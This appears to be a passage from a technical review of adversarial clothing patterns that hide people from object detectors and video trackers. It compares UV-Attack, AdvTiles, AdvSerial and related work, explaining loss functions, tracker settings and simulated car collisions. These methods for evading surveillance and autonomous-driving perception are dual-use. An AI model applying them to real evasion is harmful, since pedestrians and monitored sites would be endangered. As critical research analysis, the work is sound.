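SMPL describes a bare body, so UV-Attack models clothes and appearance with UV Volumes, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *UV Volumes for Real-time Rendering of Editable Free-view Human Performance*. UV Volumes is a kind of neural radiance field, a network that describes a scene by the density and colour at every point in space. The renderer draws each pixel by combining these values along the line of sight. An ordinary radiance field stores colours in the network's weights, which makes it hard to repaint a shirt.

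UV Volumes stores density and UV coordinates in space and keeps the colours in separate flat textures for 24 parts of the body. The colour of a pixel is

C = Σ Pₖ · Cₖ(Uₖ, Vₖ)

where Pₖ is the estimated probability that the pixel shows body part k, and Cₖ(Uₖ, Vₖ) is the colour at the matching point of that part's texture. To change the clothes, the software replaces the textures and leaves everything else alone.

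In UV-Attack, the pose determines which texture point each pixel uses, and the pattern determines the colour at that point. The gradient therefore doesn't have to pass through the radiance field, which saves a lot of computation. Li and colleagues report that changing the clothes and rendering an image takes less than half a second, compared with 15 minutes to five hours for three other models of moving people.

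### Which poses to average over

Drawing every joint angle at random from its full range would mostly produce contorted bodies. Li and colleagues instead estimated poses from a video of the wearer and added poses from a public collection of annotated photographs. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to all of them. To generate a new pose θ, they draw a list of numbers u from the mixture and compute

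θ = a · tanh(u) + b, with u drawn from Σ ωₖ N(μₖ, σₖ² I)

Here ωₖ is the weight of bell curve k, μₖ is its centre and σₖ is its width. For each joint, b is the middle of the allowed range and a is half the range's width. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no joint can leave its range. For a knee that bends from 0° to 140°, a and b are both 70°. Then u = 0 gives 70°, u = 1 gives about 123°, and even very large values of u give angles below 140°.

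Because the covariance of each bell curve is σₖ² I, joints vary independently within it, so the mixture captures the coordination of real movement only through its centres. A sampled pose can therefore combine a long stride with an arm position that no walking person would adopt, and some optimisation steps then go to poses that never occur.

The optimisation solves

minimise over z: E[s(x(z, θ, η, τ, q))]

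where x is the rendered image and s is the detector's confidence in the person box that best overlaps the figure. The average runs over pose θ, camera η, light τ and background q. The variable z is the starting noise of an image generator that produces the pattern, which the software then repeats over the clothes and distorts with random TPS warps. Li and colleagues call this expectation over pose transformation. It is EOT with pose added to the transformation family.

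### The effect of pose

Li and colleagues tested several attacks, first with pose sampling switched off and then on 1,000 poses drawn at random from the fitted mixture. The table gives success rates against an R-CNN detector, which the paper calls both Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN. The IoU threshold was 0.1 and the confidence threshold was 0.5.

| Attack | Pose sampling off | Unseen poses |
|---|---|---|
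| T-shirt method of Xu and colleagues | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| AdvTexture | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| AdvCamou | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| UV-Attack | 98.4% | 85.8% |

AdvCamou matched UV-Attack almost exactly without pose sampling but fell far behind on new poses. The drop of 72 percentage points can't be attributed to pose alone, because the second test also varied the background, camera and light, and averaged over five people. The paper gives few details of how these varied in the first test.

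Li and colleagues also changed the rival methods, rebuilding them in their own renderer, optimising them in one fixed pose, and repeating the patch designs over the body. The rebuilt AdvCamou reached 97.2%, close to the 99.4% in the original paper, so it was not a weak copy. However, it is unclear from their description whether it kept the mesh warps that made such a difference on real clothes.

The "unseen" poses were new samples from the same mixture used to train UV-Attack, so they tested it only within its training distribution. The early EOT experiments similarly drew new rotations from the range used in the optimisation. The competing attacks, by contrast, were trained on a single pose.

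Comparing versions of the same attack isolates the effect of pose better. With the same type of image generator and a fixed pose, the success rate on the new poses was 25.4%. Taking poses from video frames raised it to 82.5%, a gain of about 57 percentage points. Sampling them from the mixture, a more elaborate method, added only about three more points, bringing it to 85.8%. The fixed-pose version did almost exactly as well as AdvCamou, which suggests that training on a single pose limited both attacks more than the design of their textures did.

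In a harder test, UV-Attack succeeded in 79% of images from five recorded movement sequences that the optimisation had not used, compared with 38% for Guesmi and colleagues' patch with artificial creases. The images were still rendered, with the real movements applied to simulated people. Changing the wearer had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues optimised a pattern for one person and tested it on another, its success rate fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and habits of movement.

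### How much of the body the pattern covers

UV-Attack keeps a separate texture for each part of the body, so the researchers could cover some parts and leave others plain.

| Area covered | Success against R-CNN | Success against YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23% | 41% |
| Upper body and arms | 47% | 65% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56% | 67% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84% | 88% |

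A pattern on the upper body alone reached only 23% against R-CNN, so simulating poses does not make a small pattern effective. Comparing a chest print from 2019 with a full outfit from 2025 mixes the benefits of better simulation and more cloth, and this table suggests that the benefit of more cloth is large.

### UV-Attack on real people

For the physical tests, Li and colleagues made long-sleeved tops and trousers and filmed people moving freely. The success rates against the R-CNN detector vary from one part of the paper to another:

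| Physical test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Comparison of several detectors | 82% |
| Outdoors at three times of day | 92% to 98% |
| Classroom, home and office | 92% to 96% |
| Hallway, lawn and library | 80% to 84% |

The introduction gives a success rate of 85%, compared with 25% for AdvCamou. The 92.7% in the abstract comes from the digital test with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Different movements and distances in the videos could explain the spread, but the paper does not discuss it. The paper also gives no miss rate for the same people in ordinary clothes. About 80% is the safest figure to take from these tests, and it applies when the attacker knows the detector's weights. The same clothes succeeded in 78% of frames against Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, and 65% against Deformable DETR, which has a different design.

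AdvCaT reached 86% with people turning slowly on the spot. UV-Attack reached a similar level with people who moved freely, which is much stronger evidence that a pattern can keep working when the wearer's pose changes.

### Newer renderers

Some later work leaves out body movement. *AdvTiles*, from August 2026, uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a person as many small, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them, and gradients can flow back to their colours. The optimisation varies the camera view, apparent size, light and background, with backgrounds that include rain, dusk and night. The body's shape stays fixed, so the transformation family contains no changes of pose.

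The clothing texture is a grid whose cells each hold one of 76 small tiles. The optimisation adjusts both the tiles and their arrangement, which is meant to keep local parts of the pattern effective when folds or arms disrupt the overall pattern. AdvTexture used random crops for the same purpose.

In digital tests against YOLOv5, AdvTiles succeeded in 97.5% of images. The older patterns also did well once they covered the whole outfit:

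| Pattern | Original form | Repeated over the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA, a 2023 patch | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal, a 2026 patch | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Random camouflage scored 12.8%, about the same as the 2019 patch in its original form. Three of the repeated patterns came within three percentage points of AdvTiles, so coverage explains much of its strength in this test. AdvTiles' main advantage over these patterns is that it looks like ordinary camouflage. It did much better than AdvCaT, the other natural-looking design, which scored 73.6%.

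Distance remained a problem for AdvTiles, whose success rate fell from 95.9% at a simulated three metres to 60.8% at nine. Over the same range, random camouflage's success rate rose from 16.8% to 32.2% as the detector began to miss people anyway, so the advantage of AdvTiles shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. On real clothing, *AdvTiles* reports success above 90% at most viewing angles, but it does not give separate results for different poses.

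*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept UV-Attack's varied poses and UV Volumes renderer, but designed clothing to hide people from drones. Its success rate in simulation was 59% without training at several sizes and 93% with it, so training on a wide range of poses doesn't remove the need to train for a suitable range of distances. In the paper's tests, UV-Attack reached only 43% against Faster R-CNN. A later section examines this and other conflicts between published scores.

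### What simulation costs

Simulating the body removes the need to mark a checkerboard shirt by hand in every frame, but it requires other data. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained UV Volumes on synchronised video from calibrated cameras, with 20 or 26 views in two of their datasets and three in the hardest. Li and colleagues needed only a short video of each wearer for their physical tests, and software estimated the poses and initial UV coordinates. Errors in those estimates can carry over into the simulated person. AdvCaT needs no video of the wearer, but someone has to build a garment mesh whose flat pieces match the cloth the tailor will sew.

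A small research group could do this computing. UV-Attack ran on one gaming graphics card. Its main optimisation used 300 rounds of 100 rendered images, which would take about four hours at half a second per image, not counting a preliminary search for a good starting point. AdvTiles takes about 71.5 seconds per round for 800 rounds, or roughly 16 hours. Once Li and colleagues had a pattern for one set of people, they could adapt it to a new wearer in 100 rounds.

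### What simulation leaves out

The simulated clothes in UV-Attack follow the body too closely. UV-Attack ties its UV coordinates to body parts, so the pattern moves with the arm or thigh beneath it, and random warps approximate the folds. A real coat keeps swinging after the wearer stops, and a loose sleeve can slide along the arm. Results for one garment also may not carry over to another, given the 29% for AdvTexture's skirt, and the physical tests of AdvCaT and UV-Attack used only tops and trousers. Zhou and colleagues simulate cloth physics over a whole walk.

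The lighting is also simpler than in a real scene. UV-Attack and AdvTiles both give each point on the clothing the same colour from every viewing direction, so the cloth has no sheen. Both then use a mask to paste the figure onto a background photograph, so the person casts no shadow on the ground. Neither method includes motion blur among the conditions it varies, although much of the pattern is on the arms and legs.

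Simulating a person alone leaves out the other people and objects that can hide parts of the clothing. A renderer correctly hides the chest behind the wearer's own arm, but a bag, a bicycle or another pedestrian will block the chest only if the attacker adds one to the scene.

UV-Attack, AdvCaT and AdvTiles also optimise over separate still images. A pattern can score well on average while failing in the same part of every stride, such as when the arms cover the sides of the body. These methods' losses do not depend on whether failures are consecutive or scattered over the walk.

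## Does fooling most frames mean fooling a video system?

Fooling most frames is not enough by itself to fool a video system. Suppose two shirts are each tested on ten clips of 100 frames. The first hides its wearer in 90 frames of every clip, while the second hides its wearer in every frame of nine clips and in no frame of the tenth. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, but an alarm that goes off at the first detection catches the first wearer in all ten clips and the second in only one.

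In many video systems, a tracker links detections across frames into a path for each person, and the rest of the system acts on those paths rather than on single detections. Tracking can undo an attack by bridging the frames in which the detector fails. It can also help the attacker, because a few scattered detections may not be enough to form a path.

### How a tracker starts, keeps and drops a path

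Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the design that most trackers for driving share. For each new frame, the software does the following:

1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter, which combines past measurements with a simple model of motion, uses each object's last position and velocity to predict where its box should be now.
2. **Match.** The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes and pairs them up by overlap (IoU).
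3. **Update.** Where a pair matches, the tracker corrects the path's position and velocity.
4. **Start or drop.** A box that matches no path starts a new one only after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames. A path that matches no box survives for R frames, and then the tracker deletes it.

H screens out brief false alarms, and R preserves paths through brief misses. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for H and two seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. If the detector loses a pedestrian for one second, the filter keeps moving the predicted box at its previous speed. When the detector finds the pedestrian again, the new box usually overlaps the predicted one and the path continues.

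With these settings, the same shirt can hide one person from the tracker but not another, depending on whether the tracker was already following them. Suppose the shirt hides its wearer in 90% of the frames of a ten-second video, with each frame independent of the others. If the tracker is already following the wearer, it drops the path only after 60 misses in a row, which has a probability of about 4%. If the wearer walks into view with the shirt already on, the tracker starts a path only after six detections in a row, which has a probability of about 0.03%. Real misses are not independent, so both probabilities would be higher in practice, but the difference between the two cases comes from the tracker's design.

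### Is a 98% success rate necessary?

Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack that only erases boxes must succeed in over 98% of frames to affect the tracker's output. The tracker drops a path only after 60 consecutive frames without a detection. If one detection gets through every 60th frame, the attack succeeds in 59 of every 60 frames, or 98.3%, and the tracker never drops the path. Any higher success rate must eventually produce a gap of 60 frames.

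An attack that fools more than 98.3% of frames is certain to break a path in a long enough video, however its failures are spread. A much lower rate is enough if the failures are clustered. For example, a shirt that fails for ten seconds and then works for two breaks the path with an average success rate of 17%.

The figure also depends on a large R, and Jia and colleagues note that real systems tend to use smaller values than the recommended ones. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists R = 6 for Baidu Apollo and R = 5 for Autoware, both open driving systems. The same division gives 5/6 and 4/5, or 83% and 80%. Some of the printed garments described earlier reached such rates on the detector they were made for, at least over a few metres.

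### Moving a path instead of breaking it

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's prediction step. In Jia and colleagues' proposed attack, a patch on a vehicle makes the detector replace the correct box with a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the predicted box enough to match, so the tracker adds it to the path and infers a sideways velocity. By the time the patch stops working, the predicted box has drifted away from the vehicle. The tracker then needs H frames to start a new path for the real vehicle, and the old path can continue for up to R frames with no vehicle there.

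They tested this by altering the files of 20 traffic videos. Fooling two or three consecutive frames was enough on average, and with three frames the attack worked nearly every time. An attack that only erased boxes worked in at most about 25% of cases unless it lasted for R frames. *ControlLoc* (2024), which presents a later attack of the same kind, extends the test to driving software. It reports that hijacked paths modelled on physical tests caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3% of simulated drives with Baidu Apollo, compared with none without the attack.

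*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) optimised a printed patch for pedestrians to wear. The patch makes the detector draw a second box overlapping the wearer's own, and the tracker may then give the person's identity to the false box. The paper compared the patch with two earlier ones on recorded street scenes, using the tracker ByteTrack. One column of the table shows the loss of overall tracking accuracy relative to the number of boxes attacked. The other shows how often identities switch, as a percentage of the maximum the paper defines.

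| Pattern | Loss of accuracy | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 61.4 | 7.4 |
| AdvTexture | 42.2 | 6.0 |
| PapMOT | 94.6 | 79.5 |

The two older patterns, which target only the detector, badly degraded detection but seldom made the system confuse one person with another. When Long and colleagues removed the part of their loss that shapes the false box, the identity score for their own pattern fell to 7.2.

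The evidence that PapMOT works on real people is mostly demonstration videos. The wearer carried a flat board 50 cm wide, and the patches worked only from 0.8 to 4.1 metres away and generally within about 15° of the camera. The team leaves clothing to future work. This attack would be harder on cloth than hiding the wearer, because the pattern has to produce a false box in a suitable place while the cloth folds and turns.

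### A garment optimised over a whole walk

Still-image methods such as UV-Attack give every rendered frame the same importance. Zhou and colleagues instead optimised the textures of a shirt, trousers and a hat over complete walking sequences. They interpolated between key poses of a standard male body to get a smooth walk at about one metre per second. HOOD, a neural network trained to imitate cloth physics, then moved the shirt and trousers with the body, while the hat was a rigid dome. They varied HOOD's stiffness and density settings between sequences to cover fabrics from chiffon to denim, and fixed points at the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to keep the clothes from sliding off.

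For each frame x_t, the loss L(x_t) is the detector's confidence in the person box that best overlaps the wearer. The loss for a sequence of T frames is

L_seq = Σ w_t · L(x_t), with w_t = exp(γ L(x_t)) / Σ exp(γ L(x_k))

where the second sum runs over all frames k of the sequence. The weights add up to 1 and grow with the confidence, so the most detectable frames count most. With γ = 2, the value in the study, a frame with a confidence of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of a frame with 0.1. If one frame in ten is at 0.9 and the other nine are at 0.1, that frame gets 35% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average. A much larger γ would make the optimiser work almost entirely on the single worst frame.

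Zhou and colleagues report three measures:

- **Frames missed** is the share of frames in which the confidence is below 0.3 or the IoU is below 0.1, averaged over clips.
- **Worst-tail confidence** is the mean confidence in the most detectable tenth of each clip's frames, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Clips never detected** is the share of clips in which both the confidence and the IoU stay below those thresholds in every frame. Requiring both makes this condition stricter than the one for frames.

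They had the clothes made and filmed them from 12 directions, indoors and outdoors, with 48 clips for each version. Each clip lasted about three seconds, or about 180 frames. The table gives the results against YOLOv3, the detector used in the optimisation.

| Version, on real people | Frames missed | Worst-tail confidence | Clips never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 51.6 | 39.6% (19 clips) |
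| Without the hat | 61.7% | 73.5 | 12.5% (6 clips) |
| Without the sequence loss | 71.3% | 77.0 | 4.2% (2 clips) |
| Without cloth physics | 56.6% | 84.5 | 2.1% (1 clip) |

The detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames but still found them at least once in 29 of the 48 clips. With so few clips, the true share of clips in which the wearer is never detected could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 54%.

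Even so, 39.6% is far more than independent misses would allow. If each frame had an 86.2% chance of a miss regardless of the others, a clip of 100 frames would escape with a probability of

0.862¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000004

or about 4 times in 10 million. For 180 frames, the probability falls to two or three in a trillion. The misses must therefore cluster strongly within clips. If they clustered completely, so that each clip was either all misses or all detections, 86.2% of clips would escape. The result lies between these extremes. Since the 19 clips that escaped had a miss rate of 100%, the average in the other 29 must have been about 77%.

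Neighbouring frames at 60 frames per second look almost the same, which explains some of the clustering. The viewing direction probably explains more. Each clip shows the wearer from one chosen direction, so if the pattern works from that direction, the detector can miss the wearer for the whole clip. A camera sees someone crossing a courtyard from several directions, and the detector will find them if the pattern fails from any one. The 39.6% therefore applies to three seconds of walking, not to crossing a camera's whole field of view unseen.

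The sequence loss mattered much more for whole clips than for single frames, so looking only at frames would underestimate its contribution. Without it, the share of frames fooled fell by 15 percentage points, but the number of clips that escaped detection fell from 19 to 2, too large a drop to be chance. The effect was similar but smaller in simulation, where the share of frames fooled fell from 94.7% to 86.1% and the share of clips that escaped detection fell from 73.6% to 43.1%.

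In tests with real clothes, removing the cloth physics caused the largest fall in the share of frames fooled, from 86.2% to 56.6%. The fall in simulation, from 94.7% to 58.3%, is weaker evidence because the simulated test clips used the same cloth physics as the optimisation, which favoured the full method. The result on real clothes supports the earlier suspicion that textures tied closely to the body become less effective on loose cloth. Coverage also mattered, since leaving out the hat lowered the share of frames fooled by almost 25 points.

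It is harder to say how much of the 86.2% the pattern itself causes, because the results include no figure for ordinary clothes. In the simulated tests, all five patterns did better at a camera elevation of 70° than at 40°. The weakest, FnFAttack, rose from 7% of frames to 53%, probably because YOLOv3 often misses people seen from far above, whatever they wear. Zhou and colleagues state an elevation of about 65° for the physical tests, although a camera three metres up and three metres away looks down on a person's chest at only about 30°. This does not affect the comparison between the four versions, because the team filmed them all in the same way.

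The method also covers a narrow range of situations. The simulated person only walks in a straight line, always four metres from the camera and seen from 40° to 70° above the horizontal. The study does not show how the clothes perform when the wearer runs, sits or bends down, or when the camera is at the height of a car's windscreen. On four detectors not used in the optimisation, the real clothes hid their wearers in 63% to 84% of frames, but YOLOv3 is the only detector for which the study reports the share of clips that escaped.

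### Rewarding long runs of misses

A loss can also account for the order of the misses. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing against roadside cameras mounted several metres up. Their optimisation combines gradients from three branches. One pastes the pattern onto photographs of pedestrians, another renders people in separate random poses, and the third renders eight successive frames of a movement.

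The third branch first turns the detector's confidence O_t in frame t into a soft success score:

Ŝ_t = σ(β(τ − O_t))

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), τ is the detection threshold and β sets how sharply the score changes. Ŝ_t is close to 1 when the confidence is well below the threshold and close to 0 when it is well above. A plain count of misses would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold and give the optimiser no gradient. The loss is then a weighted failure rate:

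L_serial = 1 − Σ w_t Ŝ_t / Σ w_t

w_t = α^(T−t) · (1 + λ(Ŝ_{t−1} + Ŝ_{t−1}Ŝ_{t−2} + … + Ŝ_{t−1}⋯Ŝ_1))

The bracket measures how long the current run of misses is. The sum inside it is close to 5 after five misses in a row and resets to 0 after a detection. The number α makes earlier frames count less, and λ sets how much a long run adds to the weight.

Suppose that α and λ are both 1 and the detector finds the person in just one of eight frames. If that is the first frame, the loss is 1/29, or 0.03. If it is the last, the detection ends a run of seven misses and the loss is 8/36, or 0.22. A plain average gives 0.125 in both cases. Optimisation therefore does more to extend a run than to repair an early failure.

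Adding the loss to the method's other two components raised the success rate against YOLOv5 modestly, from 86.4% to 89.9%, but this rate is over single frames. Huang and colleagues did not report how the lengths of the runs change without the loss, so their study lacks the comparison that makes Zhou and colleagues' result convincing. A training sequence of eight frames would also last only a third of a second at 25 frames per second, much less than the two-second memory in the recommended tracker settings.

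The AdvSerial team tested complete trackers in simulation. The table shows the tracking failure rate and the longest gap, in frames, for plain clothes, AdvReal (an earlier design by mostly the same people) and AdvSerial.

| Tracker | Failure, plain | Failure, AdvReal | Failure, AdvSerial | Gap, plain | Gap, AdvReal | Gap, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 7.7% | 28.6% | 56.7% | 10 | 39 | 74 |
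| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 61.5% | 89.5% | 8 | 17 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 36.9% | 29.2% | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 | 6 | 8 |

How well the attack works depends on how much the tracker relies on the detector. DeepSort and ByteTrack need the detector's boxes to continue a path. ByteTrack also uses boxes with low scores, which should make it harder to fool, but AdvSerial apparently pushed the scores below its lower limit. QDTrack compares people's appearance across frames and lost far fewer of them. AdvReal affected QDTrack more than AdvSerial did, so AdvSerial's focus on causing continuous misses gave it no advantage against that tracker.

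SiamRPN++ searches each frame for the image patch that looks most like its target. It uses no person detector, so AdvSerial had little to suppress. This resistance is of limited use to most operators, because SiamRPN++ needs something else to identify its target and follows only one target at a time. Most surveillance and driving systems track many, as *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) points out.

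Huang and colleagues also tested Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras and past frames to detect objects in 3D. It missed 36.0% of people in plain clothes and 65.8% of people wearing AdvSerial, an increase of about 30 percentage points. They attribute the increase to consistent suppression over time. But the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, which has no sequence loss, reached 64.6% in the same test. AdvReal and another recent patch, T-SEA, reached only 36.2%, almost the same as plain clothes. Something other than continuity must explain why the T-shirt pattern, from 2019, did almost as well as AdvSerial, from 2026.

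The team's other defence test used NapGuard, which looks for adversarial patches in single images. NapGuard flagged AdvSerial in one of 525 photographs, AdvReal in 352 and T-SEA in 378. This is probably because AdvSerial joins its repeated tiles along seams that the detector responds to weakly, which leaves few of the sharp edges that NapGuard picks up.

The physical tests measured detection in single frames only. In ten videos from cameras three and five metres up, YOLOv5 detected people in ordinary clothes in every frame. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 detected people in patterned clothes.

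| Movement | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| Turning | 22% | 23% | 18% |
| Swinging the arms | 61% | 52% | 29% |
| Walking | 53% | 57% | 36% |
| Running | 49% | 42% | 16% |
| Sneaking | 17% | 12% | 8% |

AdvSerial clearly outperformed the older designs once the arms and legs moved, but it did worst on walking, which is what pedestrians do most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to limbs covering the pattern and exposing the body's outline, but that doesn't explain why running gave a much better result. A detector that finds a walking person in 36% of frames will often find them within a few frames, and whether those detections form a path depends on the tracker's settings.

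### Does a missed pedestrian change what a car does?

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian in many frames and still stop in time if its tracker has the person when the car reaches its braking distance, which is v²/2a for a speed v and a deceleration a. With hard braking at 6 m/s², this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. Missed detections closer than that come too late to affect whether the car can stop, and those beyond the range at which the detector would normally find anyone make no difference either.

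Wang and colleagues, who listed the tracker settings of Apollo and Autoware, tested this first with stop signs. They printed signs from published attacks, recorded how often four detectors found them at each distance, and used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a route planner and brakes. The best attack hid the sign in 71% of frames overall, yet the car never ran a sign at 25 to 35 mph with any of the five combinations of attack and detector. The attacks succeeded mostly at long distances. Closer in, the detector found the sign often enough for the tracker to be following it before the car had to brake.

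They then replaced the sign with a pedestrian wearing Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, with ten runs per entry. The redesigned shirt is Wang and colleagues' own version.

| Speed | YOLOv2, original | YOLOv2, redesigned | YOLOv3, original | YOLOv3, redesigned | YOLOv5, original | YOLOv5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
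| 25 mph | 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

On average, the original shirt caused a collision in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. Speed made a large difference because a faster car has to detect the pedestrian from further away, where the detector is easier to fool.

The redesign changes only the sizes over which EOT averages. Earlier attacks sampled every size within a range equally often. An object of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so a sign appears around 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears around 100 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues sampled sizes in that proportion and left out distances that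 cannot affect the braking. In the tests with stop signs, each change alone helped only a little, but together they raised the rate at which the car ran the sign by about 70 percentage points. As with cloth, the attack improved because its transformations were closer to the real situation.

The collision rates are rough estimates. The researchers marked the four corners of the print area in real videos and pasted the pattern in digitally instead of filming someone in a printed shirt, so the test leaves out printing and most of the fabric's folding. The table also has no collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, whom detectors sometimes miss at a distance. Both omissions probably make the shirt look more dangerous than it is.

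The simulation also has an error that could make it underestimate collisions. It drops detections at random, frame by frame, at the measured rate for each distance, whereas the real misses in Zhou and colleagues' clips come in runs. A tracker deletes a path after a run of misses, so clustered misses could cause more collisions than random ones at the same average rate.

Other simulated tests have tried to make a car react to a patterned pedestrian rather than overlook one. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 attack in which a pedestrian's clothing made a driving program speed up and hit people standing still. They object that the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, which kept a large patch constantly in view.

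In their own experiment, pedestrians on the pavement wore a picture of a red flower, altered to make a detector report a stop sign. One standing pedestrian raised the driving program's average number of stop-sign reports from 10.1 to 18.2 per run, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, had no effect while they stood still. When they walked at the car's speed and stayed in its view, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

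Keeping the pattern in view for longer clearly mattered, since the car never stopped in any version of the experiment with standing pedestrians. It is doubtful that the adversarial alteration contributed anything. The car also stopped in three runs out of ten with the ordinary flower picture and in one with plain shirts. With so few runs, even the difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and one with plain shirts could easily be chance.

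## Why do published success rates for the same garment disagree?

Published success rates for the same design can differ by more than 70 percentage points. Research teams use different detectors, poses and camera positions, and they often test their own reconstruction of another team's pattern. The table compares four digital tests of AdvTexture (the repeating pattern from 2022), AdvCaT (the 2023 camouflage that some papers call AdvCamou) and UV-Attack.

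| Tested by | Detector | Poses | Camera elevation | Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | UV-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fast R-CNN | 1,000 random poses | 0° to 30° | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.75% | 25.5% | 85.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | varied poses | 2° to 18° | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12.1% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | a walk | 40° to 70° | 0.3 | 0.1 | 80.7% | 40.8% | – |
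| *AdvTiles* | YOLOv5 | one fixed pose | not stated | not stated | not stated | 39.1% | 73.6% | – |

The elevations in the first two rows are the ranges used in the optimisation, because neither paper gives a separate range for the test.

The ranking of the designs also changes from test to test. AdvCaT beat AdvTexture in two of the four tests and lost in the other two. The only consistent result was that each team's own design came first, with success rates of 85.8% for UV-Attack, 93.0% for VFACamou (Yan's clothing against drones), 94.7% for Zhou's outfit and 97.5% for AdvTiles.

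Different teams can get similar results when their test conditions match. The AdvCaT paper reports success rates of 99% for its own pattern and 22% for AdvTexture against Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.1. Li and colleagues got 97.2% and 22.5% with pose sampling switched off. When published rates disagree, then, the papers are more likely to be measuring different things under the same name than reporting false figures.

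### How the overlap threshold changes a score

Raising the IoU threshold turns badly placed boxes into misses, which makes the attack look better although the detector's output is the same. Yan and colleagues measured success rates at four thresholds:

| Design and detector | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture, Faster R-CNN | 8.1% | 12.1% | 37.2% | 62.2% |
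| UV-Attack, Faster R-CNN | 44.0% | 43.3% | 45.4% | 46.6% |
| AdvTexture, YOLOv8 | 28.1% | 26.6% | 27.8% | 26.8% |

On Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture's success rate rises 54 points between the lowest threshold and the highest. In roughly that share of images, an intruder alarm would still have gone off, because the detector confidently reported a person in about the right place, even though its best box fitted poorly. The ranking of the designs also depends on the threshold, with UV-Attack far ahead at 0.1 and AdvTexture ahead at 0.5.

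YOLOv8 behaved differently. It either drew a good box around the person in AdvTexture or drew none, so the threshold made almost no difference.

Some of the rates in the table fall slightly as the threshold rises, which is impossible if the same images are used at every threshold. Yan's team probably drew new random images for each one, so differences of a point or two in these results are noise.

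The papers disagree even when they use the same threshold. At 0.5, AdvTexture scores 17.9% in the UV-Attack paper, 62.2% in the VFACamou paper and 82.3% in Zhou's.

### How the confidence threshold changes a score

The confidence threshold can matter just as much. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) optimised a separate square patch against each of 11 recent models and pasted it digitally onto photographs of people. The patch for GDINO-Tiny, which detects whatever a text prompt names, succeeded in 4.5% of images at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and in 81.2% at 0.4. For YOLO11s, a more conventional detector, the rate rose only from 67.2% at 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7.

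Among the four papers compared, though, this threshold doesn't explain why Zhou's team reported by far the highest of the three scores for AdvTexture. They used 0.3, which makes it harder for an attack to succeed than the 0.5 used by Li's and Yan's teams, so it should have lowered their score.

### Size and camera height

UV-Attack's fall from 85.8% to 43.3% is the easiest conflict to explain. Both teams took their digital people from the same collection of recorded movements and used the same kind of renderer, the same thresholds and closely related detectors. But Yan's team shrank the people to between 0.3 and 0.45 of their original size to imitate the view from a drone. Their own design lost 34 points when they optimised it without this variation in size. The same loss would lower UV-Attack's score to about 52%, which would explain most of the drop. This is a rough estimate, because the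 two designs need not lose the same amount.

AdvTexture's 80.7% in Zhou's test is harder to explain. Li and colleagues also tested AdvTexture on YOLOv3 and got only 8.4%, so the choice of detector isn't the reason. Camera height explains part of the gap, because detectors often miss people filmed from far above. In Zhou's test, AdvTexture's success rate rose from 67.1% with the camera 40° above the horizontal to 91.7% at 70°, and AdvCaT's rose from 21.0% to 58.2%. But at 40°, the weakest pattern hid the wearer in only 7% of frames, so most of AdvTexture's 67.1% at that angle must come from the pattern itself.

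The success rate is still 8.4% in one paper and 67.1% in another, on the same detector and at the same IoU threshold. The two tests placed cameras at different heights, and the simulated people moved and dressed differently. The two teams also made their copies of AdvTexture differently.

### Rivals rebuilt by competitors

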